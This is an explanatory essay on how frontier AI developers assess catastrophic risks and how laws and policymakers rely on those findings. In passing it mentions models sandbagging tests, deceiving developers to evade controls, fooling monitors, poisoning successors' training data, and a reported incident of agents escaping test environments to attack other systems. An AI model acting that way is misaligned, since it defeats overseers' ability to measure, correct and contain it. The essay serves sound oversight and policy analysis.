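# How AI developers' own risk assessments can inform policy, and how far they can be relied on

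## What do AI developers assess, and who sees the results?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A small number of developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train such models and offer access to them. They also test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it might act against the wishes of the people who run it. They judge how serious the risk is, decide what to do about it, and publish part of what they found. The developers earn money from the models they assess, and laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now rely on their judgements.

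A statute needs a more precise definition of a frontier model than "most capable of its time". California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses the amount of computing power spent on training. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later rounds of training. The heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million. The legislature seems to have expected these figures to become outdated, since a state department must recommend updates to the definitions every year.

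### What the tests cover, and when they happen

Developers largely agree on which worst cases to assess. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of current practice by the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, focuses on three: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automated cyberattacks; and AI research that a model carries out on its own. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive people and undermine their control over it.

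Automated research is on this list because it could speed up AI development, although research itself harms nobody. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, explains the concern in its *Technical primer* of November 2026. Companies already have AI agents write code and run experiments for the next generation of models. If better models take over more of that work, capabilities could grow faster than anyone can measure them or build protections against their misuse.

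The lists diverge beyond this core. METR, a research organisation that also tests models, compared twelve companies' published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Meta's policy covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Google DeepMind's added harmful manipulation and misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend. Most of the policies did not cover everyday harms such as bias. Only Cohere and NVIDIA included discrimination, and by METR's count neither had set capability thresholds, which are levels fixed in advance at which a company commits to taking stated precautions. Developers do test for everyday harmful output in other ways. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes evaluators who ask a model for abusive, misleading or dangerous material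 and check whether it refuses.

Testing starts during training, but early scores can be of little use because a raw model may fail at tasks it will be able to do after fine-tuning, the later training that shapes its behaviour. Developers then use the new model inside the company, often for weeks or months, before the public can use it, and outsiders see little of this stage. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it.

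*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model in internal use may write code, generate training data or help to evaluate other models. If it is misaligned or compromised, it could distort safety research or poison its successor's training data, so internal use is a risk to assess in its own right. Developers test the model further before release and again afterwards, when far more people use it and try things that the testers did not.

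### Evaluation, assessment, finding

People often use these words as if they meant the same thing. An invented case shows why they don't.

Suppose a developer recruits forty volunteers with no laboratory training to try a harmless procedure that requires some of the skills needed to work with a dangerous pathogen. Twenty can use its new model, and the other twenty have only the internet. Nine people with the model finish the procedure, compared with six without it. This is an *evaluation*, a structured test that produces a result. Here, the result describes only how these forty people did on this one procedure.

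The *risk assessment* is the reasoning that turns this result into a judgement about harm. The developer's staff ask whether a gap of three people could be luck, as it easily could with groups this small. They ask about *elicitation*, the effort to bring out the most the model can do, including whether the volunteers knew how to question it well. They ask whether this procedure is what stops an amateur from building a weapon, or whether something else does. They also consider *safeguards*, the measures that lower risk, such as refusals, monitoring and limits on who gets access.

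Finally, they write the *finding*, a sentence stating that the model has not crossed the threshold at which it would give a novice significant help towards a biological weapon. Another team could start from the same nine and six, worry more about the small sample, and conclude from the same evaluation that it cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. A legislator who sees only the finding cannot tell which of these judgements led to it.

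### Where the findings appear

Five kinds of document matter here, and they differ in how much of this chain they show the reader. A *safety framework* is the developer's standing policy on which risks it tests for, where its thresholds lie and how it will respond. A *system card* accompanies a particular model and describes its tests and safeguards. A *risk report* uses evidence to argue how much risk the developer's models pose, and may cover a model that only staff can use. The fourth kind is a report sent to a regulator in confidence. An *incident report* is sent to officials after something has gone wrong.

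| Document | Author | Reader | Usual omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer | Anyone | Results for any particular model; security details and trade secrets |
| System card | The developer, normally at release | Anyone | Models that only staff use; how far the model works unsupervised inside the company |
| Risk report | The developer | The public, often in a redacted or summary version; regulators and chosen reviewers may see more | Weak points that an attacker or a disloyal employee could exploit |
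| Confidential report to a regulator | The developer | A small circle of officials | The full assessment, where the law asks only for a summary |
| Incident report | The developer; in California members of the public may also file one | Officials; in California the legislature and governor also get anonymised totals each year | Near misses and events below the legal bar |

The same information can be public in one place and confidential in another. In California, a developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model, and *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that it can do so in a system card. The comparable European disclosures go to regulators. For internal use of a model, a California developer sends a summary to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, every three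 months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, and this summary is exempt from the state's public-records law. A model could be used inside a company for six weeks and go on sale before the next summary was due.

The rules also specify little about what a report on internal use must contain. Maheshwari and colleagues find that developers keep "significant discretion" over the contents, especially under SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, whose texts are brief. The information companies volunteer tends to be general. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that its researchers used Codex, its coding model, to monitor and debug a training run, and Anthropic's statement that its staff used Mythos widely late in the model's development. They propose that developers also disclose how long models run without a human steering them, what share of changes to the training process a human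 expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to make a model fool its monitors.

Developers have good reason to withhold some information. A full description of a monitoring system would help anyone trying to evade it, and details of computing budgets would help competitors. Charnock and colleagues think that developers could address most of these concerns by publishing summaries and giving fuller reports to regulators or trusted reviewers. They concede that a company may still not want to reveal that its models work with little supervision, because the admission could invite scrutiny. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company left something out to protect security or its reputation.

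Incident reports leave out the most, because so few events qualify. California's statute covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that come true. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) omits this last ground. Advocates of stricter rules want the threshold lowered to include events like those of 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and attacked other organisations' systems.

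### Why governments depend on developers

Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, but the developer holds much of the other information a government would want. Before release, only the developer has the model. The developer also has the training data. Without that data, an outsider cannot directly check whether a model scored well on a test because the questions were in its training. The developer's usage records show what people ask for and what the model does in response. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), some of whose authors worked at Google DeepMind, calls this an "inherent information deficit" between industry and government. It contrasts this with aviation, where regulators may inspect new aircraft technology themselves, and with finance, where they have privileged access to new products.

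Governments can demand records more easily than they can obtain expertise. Developers hold much of that expertise, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. The guide's contributors illustrate how people change jobs within the field. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, while another writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential summaries.

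Britain has built up its own expertise in testing AI models, but it depends on developers' goodwill to use it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) observes that the country's AI Security Institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, but has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, likewise warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public body and the company disagree about safety. The committee had heard evidence that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to a summary by the Society for Computers & Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an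 AI Safety and Security Bill*.

This dependence extends to heads of government. When the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, became concerned in 2026 that AI might soon improve itself with little human involvement, he took a briefing from the Institute and also telephoned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He pressed them on what they were seeing in their own research, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. They had evidence he could not get elsewhere, and he had limited means of checking their answers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in the United States, one of which would reduce such dependence by placing government evaluators inside the companies, but Congress has not passed it.

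### Three routes from a finding to policy

A finding can affect policy through the company's own commitments. The developer has committed in its safety framework to take certain precautions if a model crosses a threshold, and a finding that the model has crossed it should trigger them without any official's involvement. Governments sometimes add to such promises without making them law. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the White House agreed in December 2026 to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of that month to monitor model safety.

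Some laws also require developers to report their findings, or a summary of them, to the public or an official, whether or not the developer would have chosen to share them. According to the lawyer Tam in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, California's law took effect in January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. A law can give officials the power to receive a report without giving them the power to act on it.

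Researchers, journalists and legislative staff also read published system cards and risk reports and use them in their own arguments. This use has no fixed consequence and often leaves no visible record. SB 53 came about partly through public expert advice of this kind. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, rewrote the bill in 2025 around the recommendations of a group of AI experts the governor had convened, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The law's preamble cites the group's report and testimony at legislative hearings as reflecting advances in what models can do.

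In practice the routes overlap. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into public accountability. The law's preamble supports this reading, noting that the major developers already published safety frameworks but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. The law is also meant to add to the evidence. AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in the wrong practices, while late ones leave people exposed, and Ziosi and colleagues see the required reports as a way to learn enough to write better rules later.

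## How does a test result become a statement about risk?

Developers turn a test score into a finding about risk in six steps. They describe a path to harm, choose a test that represents part of that path, elicit the model's best performance, compare the result with a threshold, account for safeguards, and judge the remaining risk.

The last step combines two activities that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) treats as separate stages. Analysing a risk means working out how likely and how severe it is. Evaluating it means deciding whether it is acceptable, which is partly an ethical question and can't be settled by test results alone.

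### From a danger to a test

Developers begin with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm and how. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they usually write it with outside specialists, using historical cases and expert views of what future models will be able to do. A threat model for a biological weapon might include the steps of choosing a pathogen, obtaining it, growing it and releasing it.

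If developers miss a path to harm in their threat modelling, later steps cannot make up for it, because nobody will design a test for that path. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, think that developers may be able to defend their list of paths when the danger is a human attacker, since specialists can work out what an attacker would try. They are much less hopeful when the danger is a model acting on its own, because it might notice a path that people would miss. One of the claims that Anthropic sets out to defend in its *Risk Report* (2026) is that its threat modelling is sufficient.

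Testers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they need indirect tests. The Frontier Model Forum describes three approaches. The least demanding is to compare the new model's scores on standard question sets with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe enough. The second is to examine a bottleneck, the step that specialists believe stops most attackers. The most demanding is to simulate a large part of the path to a weapon, with one group of people using the model and another working without it. A model that is plainly weaker than its predecessors may need only the first approach, while a stronger one may need all three.

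A poor result on a test that stands in for a dangerous task is reassuring only if an attacker would need the tested skill. For example, a model that fails a test of whether it can teach a beginner to grow cells may still help an attacker find someone else to grow them. Barnett and Thiergart state the condition strictly, requiring that success at the test be necessary for success at the dangerous task.

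The testers must also get the model to do its best. It may score below its ability because it refused to answer, the testers prompted it poorly, or it underperformed on purpose. Testers can vary the wording, supply tools, and use a version without the usual safety training. Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving testers more access than attackers will have, such as the freedom to retrain the model, while the public gets only monitored access. If the testers still can't get the model to do something dangerous, an attacker with less access probably can't either. This reasoning doesn't apply to the risk that a model might act by itself. To assess that risk, testers need to bring out nearly everything the model can do, and Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to know whether they have.

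The next step is to compare the test result with a threshold. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a typical threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy a weapon of mass destruction. Since the test result is a number, someone has to decide how high it must be to count as "significantly" helping. Some safety frameworks prescribe particular safeguards once a model crosses the threshold. Others call for a second assessment of how much risk remains with the safeguards in place.

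### Putting numbers on the risk

Safety engineers commonly define risk by the probability and the severity of harm, and Ziosi and colleagues adopt a definition of this kind from an international product-safety standard. For deliberate misuse, it helps to split the probability into two parts:

**expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × damage from each success**

As an invented example, suppose that 20 groups attempt a biological attack each year, and that each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding with existing tools. The expected number of successful attacks is then 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 a year, or one every fifty years on average. If a new model raises the chance to 0.3% and every group uses it, the expected number rises to 0.06 a year, or about one successful attack every seventeen years.

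If safeguards stop three uses in four, fifteen groups get no help from the model, so they still succeed 0.1% of the time and contribute 0.015 attacks a year. The other five get past the safeguards, succeed 0.3% of the time and also contribute 0.015. The total is 0.03, half the figure without safeguards but still above the 0.02 without the model. If each successful attack killed 1,000 people, the expected deaths would be 20 a year without the model, 60 with the unprotected model and 30 with the protected one.

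It could take many years to discover a mistake in these figures. Even at 0.06 attacks a year, there is a 55% chance of no attacks in ten years, so a developer could underestimate the risk threefold and see no sign of the error in that time.

The developer can't fill in the whole formula by itself:

| Part of the formula | What the developer can find out | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
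| Number of attempts | Suspicious requests on its own service | Police and intelligence knowledge of groups that are trying, including those that use other tools |
| Chance of success without the model | How beginners do in a trial with only the internet | Specialists' knowledge of past attempts and why they failed |
| Chance of success with the model | Test scores, and trials with and without the model | Specialists' judgement of whether the tested step is the one that stops attackers |
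| Share of uses that safeguards stop | How often its testers get past them; which requests it blocks | Evidence of misuse that its monitoring missed |
| Damage | Very little | Public-health knowledge of how a disease spreads and what vaccines and hospitals could do |

The parts can also affect one another. Some people might attempt an attack only because a capable model is available. If ten more groups did so, the unprotected figure would be 30 × 0.003 = 0.09 attacks a year. A trial with volunteers would not measure this effect, because the organisers tell the volunteers to try.

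A risk assessment can go out of date when the safeguards change, even if the model stays the same. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5, then its strongest general-access model, by about 85%. The company wanted to stop turning away harmless requests, and it kept its bar on work such as virology and toxicology. The 85% figure covers blocked requests of every kind, so it can't be used to tell whether dangerous requests now get through more often. In the invented example, if a change meant that the safeguards stopped only two uses in four, the remaining risk would rise from 0.03 to 0.04.

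### Added risk and total risk

The example supports two different summaries. The *absolute* risk with safeguards is 0.03 attacks a year. The *marginal* risk, which is the amount this model adds, is 0.01. A developer deciding whether to release the model has reason to look at the marginal figure, since the other 0.02 would exist without the model. A health ministry deciding how much vaccine to stockpile needs the absolute figure.

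The marginal figure depends on what the developer counts as already available. Suppose two companies release equally capable models in the same month, and together the releases raise the risk from 0.02 to 0.03. Each company can correctly say that its own release adds almost nothing, given that the other exists, so neither company's figure includes the increase.

Small steps can hide an increase in the same way. If ten successive models each raise an attacker's chance of success by a tenth over the previous model, the tenth leaves it about 2.6 times as high as at the start. A developer that compares each model only with the last will never see a large change. Comparing a new model with an older one that the developer has judged safe is quick and sensible, but the developer also needs to return now and then to a fixed baseline, such as what people can do with no AI model.

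### Measuring added risk in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of its kind, which used such a baseline. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 had the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without instructors on five tasks that together model the laboratory work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

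The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The results are therefore compatible with AI models cutting a beginner's chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

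The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the rate they actually saw without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that the models add no danger.

Other results point to a modest benefit. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. More of the AI group reached almost every intermediate step the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

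The top of that range is probably the most useful number for policy, because it is evidence against a very large effect, say a tenfold one, for these models, users and tasks. It deserves less confidence than an equally precise planned result, because the team added this analysis when the planned one had too few successes to work with. It also provides little information about worst-case risk, and the researchers warn against using their results to estimate it. Two in five of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, although the models could have used one to check participants' work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Attackers with more practice might get more out of the same systems.

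When applied to the invented example, the trial's main result gives a wide range of possible risk. If the models multiply the starting 0.02 attacks a year by anything from 0.24 to 2.62, the new figure is between about 0.005 and 0.05. The other terms still have to come from the example, because the trial did not cover how many people would attempt an attack or how much damage they would do. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

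Participants in the trial, who were paid by the hour, attended more than 20,000 hours of sessions in a working biology laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for the trial, though the researchers report that funders had no authority over its design. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models before the eight-week trial ended, and the results appeared six months after the last session. A developer that releases models a few weeks apart can't run a trial like this for each one, and has to rely more on comparison and judgement.

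### The Claude Opus 5.5 findings on weapons

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published with the model on 22 September, assesses the model against the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with making weapons of known kinds, and CB-2 concerns help with making novel ones. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 should count as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

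For CB-1, Anthropic writes that it "treats" the model as having these capabilities. This wording lets the company take precautions without first proving that a beginner could build a weapon with the model's help, so the finding is compatible with the weak effect that Hong and colleagues measured in older models. As evidence, the card's executive summary reports that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly across Anthropic's tests from Claude Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of a model that the company had released three weeks earlier. Anthropic therefore gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as the more restricted version, Fable 5.1. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), organisations whose biological research suffers from these restrictions can apply to a verification programme to get past them.

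Anthropic's judgement on CB-2 also relies on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. The company had found weaknesses in that model that it considered disqualifying, and Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of them. Anthropic reasons that these weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can substitute for scarce human expertise, and concludes that the model falls short of the threshold.

A later exercise gives some idea of these weaknesses. Anthropic had teams use its next model, Mythos 5.2, to work on scenarios, including one about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the results. Graders thought the reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for reports made with Opus 5.5. But no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Like earlier models, Mythos 5.2 cited research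 that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. These models evidently save a good deal of time, but they still lack a good specialist's judgement.

This is better evidence than a test that simply found no danger, because the testers saw particular faults that would hinder an attacker. But it doesn't rule out the danger, which would require showing that an attacker needs the judgement the model lacks and can't get it elsewhere. thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 belongs below CB-2 but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what score would have put the model above CB-2.

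When a developer assesses each model by comparing it with its predecessor, any uncertainty about the earlier judgement also carries over to the new one. Anthropic was somewhat uncertain about its CB-2 judgement in the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The corresponding passage in the Opus 5.5 summary relies on that judgement but does not mention the uncertainty.

Anthropic has also changed the threshold. Previously, a model met it if it could significantly help threat actors make novel weapons. Now the model must be able to substitute for the expertise of world-leading specialists. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi calls the new threshold strictly harder to meet and objects that Anthropic described the change as a clarification in a system card. The company's policy document called it a revision.

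The wording could decide a close case. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Mythos 5, an earlier model in the same line, could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors if it had no safeguards. The company still placed the model below CB-2, but acknowledged that the judgement was much less clear. That placement would have been harder to defend under the older wording.

### The Claude Opus 5.5 finding on AI research

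Anthropic's threshold for automated research works differently because it concerns the speed of AI development, so there are no attackers to count and no particular injury to estimate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes two ways to reach the threshold. A model could substitute for the company's researchers, or AI could dramatically accelerate progress.

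For Opus 5.5, Anthropic concludes that neither has happened. It rates the model's research abilities as equal to or slightly above those of Mythos 5.1, and still far from replacing its scientists and engineers. It also says its internal measures do not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". That phrase excludes a doubling that lasted only a few weeks, and any extra speed that came from hiring more researchers or buying more computers. To work out how much of a speedup came from AI, someone would have to estimate how fast the company would have moved without it, which nobody can observe directly.

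Anthropic has nearly all the evidence on this question, including its staff's experience and its records of past projects. But saying that its measures "do not show" the acceleration is weaker than saying they rule it out. How reassuring the weaker claim is depends on how well the measures would have detected a doubling.

Anthropic adds that external testing was consistent with its conclusion. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two outside evaluators, METR and Frontier Design. METR (2026) examined whether AI was dramatically accelerating research at Anthropic, using evidence that included five tasks and ten business days of access to the model. It called its evaluation preliminary and said it did not aim to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR's work can therefore support Anthropic's finding but not confirm it.

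By November, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3, according to thezvi. The estimate concerned a later model that only Anthropic's staff could use, so it does not overturn the September finding on Opus 5.5. But thezvi argued that, given this estimate, Anthropic could not confidently place Mythos 5.2 below the threshold of 2. When the best estimate is this close to the threshold, the finding depends largely on whether the developer has to show that the model is below it or critics have to show that it is above.

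## Which ethical judgements does a risk finding leave open?

When an estimate falls very close to a threshold, someone has to decide which mistake to risk. Anthropic could wrongly place a model above the threshold and take expensive precautions unnecessarily, or wrongly place it below and go without precautions it needed. The data can't settle which mistake is worse. Philosophers of science call the chance of making such a mistake *inductive risk*, and have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether scientists should weigh it themselves or leave that to the people who use their results.

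### How much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner held that the worse a mistake would be, the stronger the evidence must be. A company checking a drug for a lethal ingredient should demand more certainty than one checking belt buckles for defects. He wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be, before they set off the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

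Douglas found in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists make such judgements long before they accept or reject a hypothesis. Her main example is a 1978 Dow Chemical study of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver three times, the second time for the US Environmental Protection Agency and the third for the paper industry, and counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven experts in the third review could not readily agree, so they voted, and Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after their count.

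A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will miss some cancers, which may make regulation too weak, while calling them all cancerous may make it too strict. Officials see only the totals, so they can't correct for either habit. Someone grading a model's answers about pathogens has the same choice whenever an answer is nearly right. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) extends the argument to machine-learning benchmarks, using the example of a challenge to predict how people's lives turn out, in which scores were low. If researchers wrongly conclude that lives are hard to predict, governments may pass up useful policies, and if they wrongly conclude the opposite, governments may trust algorithms that fail people.

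### Reporting the probability instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. Suppose that tests make it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That might be good enough for vaccinating pet monkeys but not children. The hypothesis doesn't specify who will get the vaccine, so a scientist who tried to weigh the consequences of a mistake would have to guess.

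Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2%, and has therefore judged the evidence for that figure to be good enough. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, thinks that assessors can address this worry by including their doubts in the probability and telling decision-makers how firm it is, as climate scientists do. He thinks they can handle many of Douglas's hidden choices by running several models and showing how the answer changes. He also takes seriously the objection that scientists have no special authority to impose their values on everyone else. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, arguing that in practice they can't avoid value judgements.

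Jeffrey's proposal works best when one person estimates the risk and somebody else makes the decision. With frontier models, the developer usually does both and also writes the threshold. It also tends to report a verdict instead of the probability Jeffrey would want, so readers can't see how it treated its doubts. With Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic resolved its doubts in favour of caution for known kinds of weapons (CB-1) but not for novel ones (CB-2). There may be good reasons to prefer a false alarm to a missed danger in one case and not in the other. If Anthropic published a range of probabilities for each threshold, readers could apply their own standard.

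MacGillivray points out that in many regulated fields, rules fix the standard of evidence, which leaves assessors less room for their own values. Regulators may also fix how much risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In Britain's nuclear industry, an annual risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

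*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) observed that AI companies have defined their thresholds by what a model can do. A capability threshold doesn't specify how likely a given number of deaths must be before the risk is unacceptable. A developer could therefore correctly assess what its model can do without showing that the risk is acceptable.

### When a 2% risk justifies delay

Suppose a developer finds a 2% chance that its model is dangerous enough to cause a disaster if released now, and a delay would prevent the disaster. A simple rule is to delay when:

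**probability of disaster × harm from disaster > cost of delay**

If the disaster would be 200 times as bad as the delay, the cut-off is 1/200, or 0.5%, so a developer that finds a 2% risk should wait. If it would be 20 times as bad, the cut-off is 5%, and the developer should release the model. People who agree on the finding can therefore disagree about what to do. If the delay would only halve the chance of disaster, the cut-offs double to 1% and 10%, which still lead to opposite decisions.

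How much testing the developer needs also depends on how bad the disaster would be. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean test result should change someone's mind. Suppose a dangerous model would give a harmful answer to one test prompt in 1,000, and an acceptable model to one in 2,000. If testers try 520 independent prompts and get no harmful answers, that result is 0.77 times as likely from the dangerous model as from the acceptable one. It lowers the developer's 2% estimate only to about 1.5%. By the same formula, the developer would need about 2,800 prompts without a harmful answer to reach 0.5%. A developer that judges the harm to be 20 times as bad as delay doesn't need the extra tests, because 2% is already below its cut-off.

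The rule depends on the quality of its inputs, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that cost-benefit analysis works poorly under deep uncertainty and for harms that nobody can price. Jeffrey discusses a rule that needs no probabilities, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but he considers it extremely pessimistic. A developer that followed it would delay any model that could conceivably cause a disaster. A more moderate response is to add a safety margin, for example by delaying at 1% when the formula gives a threshold of 5%. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often include no margin.

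### Whether the people at risk have a say

The delay rule ignores whether people have agreed to the risk they face. Someone who buys access to a model has chosen to use it, but most people who would die in an engineered epidemic have made no such choice. Doctors may not experiment on people without their consent, even when the experiment would probably do more good than harm. It is hard to see why a software company should be freer than a doctor to put strangers at risk.

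Nobody can ask everyone in the world for permission to impose a risk. If each person had a veto, nobody could build an airport or a chemical plant, and one refusal could stop a model that might help many others. Democracies usually let an accountable body set the limit on risk, as aviation regulators do. It is therefore reasonable to demand a public procedure, even though it can't secure each person's permission.

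Developers have done little to consult the public on how much risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 0% for public consultation because it found no evidence that the company had asked the public or regulators what level of risk they would accept. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes settling the acceptable failure rate through public debate before a system is deployed, and recording the reasons so that regulators and affected people can challenge them. Fixing the rate early would also stop a company from choosing one that fits its test results.

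An opinion poll would not be enough to settle how much risk is acceptable. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited. The survey shows that the public is divided, but not whether people would accept a 2% or a 0.02% chance of disaster in return for better medicines.

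### Whether a competitor's risk makes a difference

If a competitor already sells an equally dangerous model, a developer can argue that withholding its own would protect nobody, because attackers would use the other one. It can add that its customers would lose a useful product and that the market might go to a less careful company. Ziosi and colleagues note a similar principle in European transport regulation, where a new system must be no riskier than the state of the art.

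But the transport rule compares a new system with an accepted standard, while a competitor's release may show only that another company was willing to take the risk. A second model can also add danger even if it is no more capable, since attackers who fail to get past one company's safeguards can try the other's. It also makes the first release harder to reverse, because withdrawing one model would leave the other on sale. If every company uses its competitors' releases as the baseline, the total risk can keep rising unnoticed, which Ziosi and colleagues call the "boiling frog" problem.

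A small marginal risk gives no reason to think that the total risk is acceptable. A developer that relies on a comparison with a competitor's model should at least show that attackers could get the same help from that model just as easily.

### Who gains and who bears the loss

The best argument for adding up everyone's gains and losses is that delaying a model's release can also kill people. If the model would help researchers find a treatment six months sooner, some patients will die because of the delay, and their deaths count as much as those of an attacker's victims. The objection is that adding up gains and losses lets one person's gain cancel another's death. The company and its customers get much of the benefit, while an epidemic caused by an attacker could kill people in countries where the company sells nothing.

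The table below uses invented figures to apply the delay rule to the same release from three points of view. The middle row covers the company, its customers and people who don't use the model.

| Whose gains and losses count | Cost of delay | Harm from disaster | Cut-off | Decision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's | $100 million | $200 million | 50% | Release |
| Everyone's | $1 billion | $20 billion | 5% | Release |
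| Those of people who don't use the model | $10 million | $15 billion | about 0.07% | Delay |

If the company had to pay for the full $20 billion of harm, its cut-off would fall from 50% to 0.5%, and it would delay. That is stricter than the 5% cut-off for everyone together, because the company would bear all the harm but receive only a tenth of the benefit. Payment also can't compensate the dead, so liability only partly answers the objection.

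A similar problem arises when a developer offsets one risk against another. Ziosi and colleagues describe a safety principle that allows one risk to increase if other risks fall by at least as much, but the people who face the increased risk may not be the ones who benefit from the reductions.

### Harms outside the catastrophic tests

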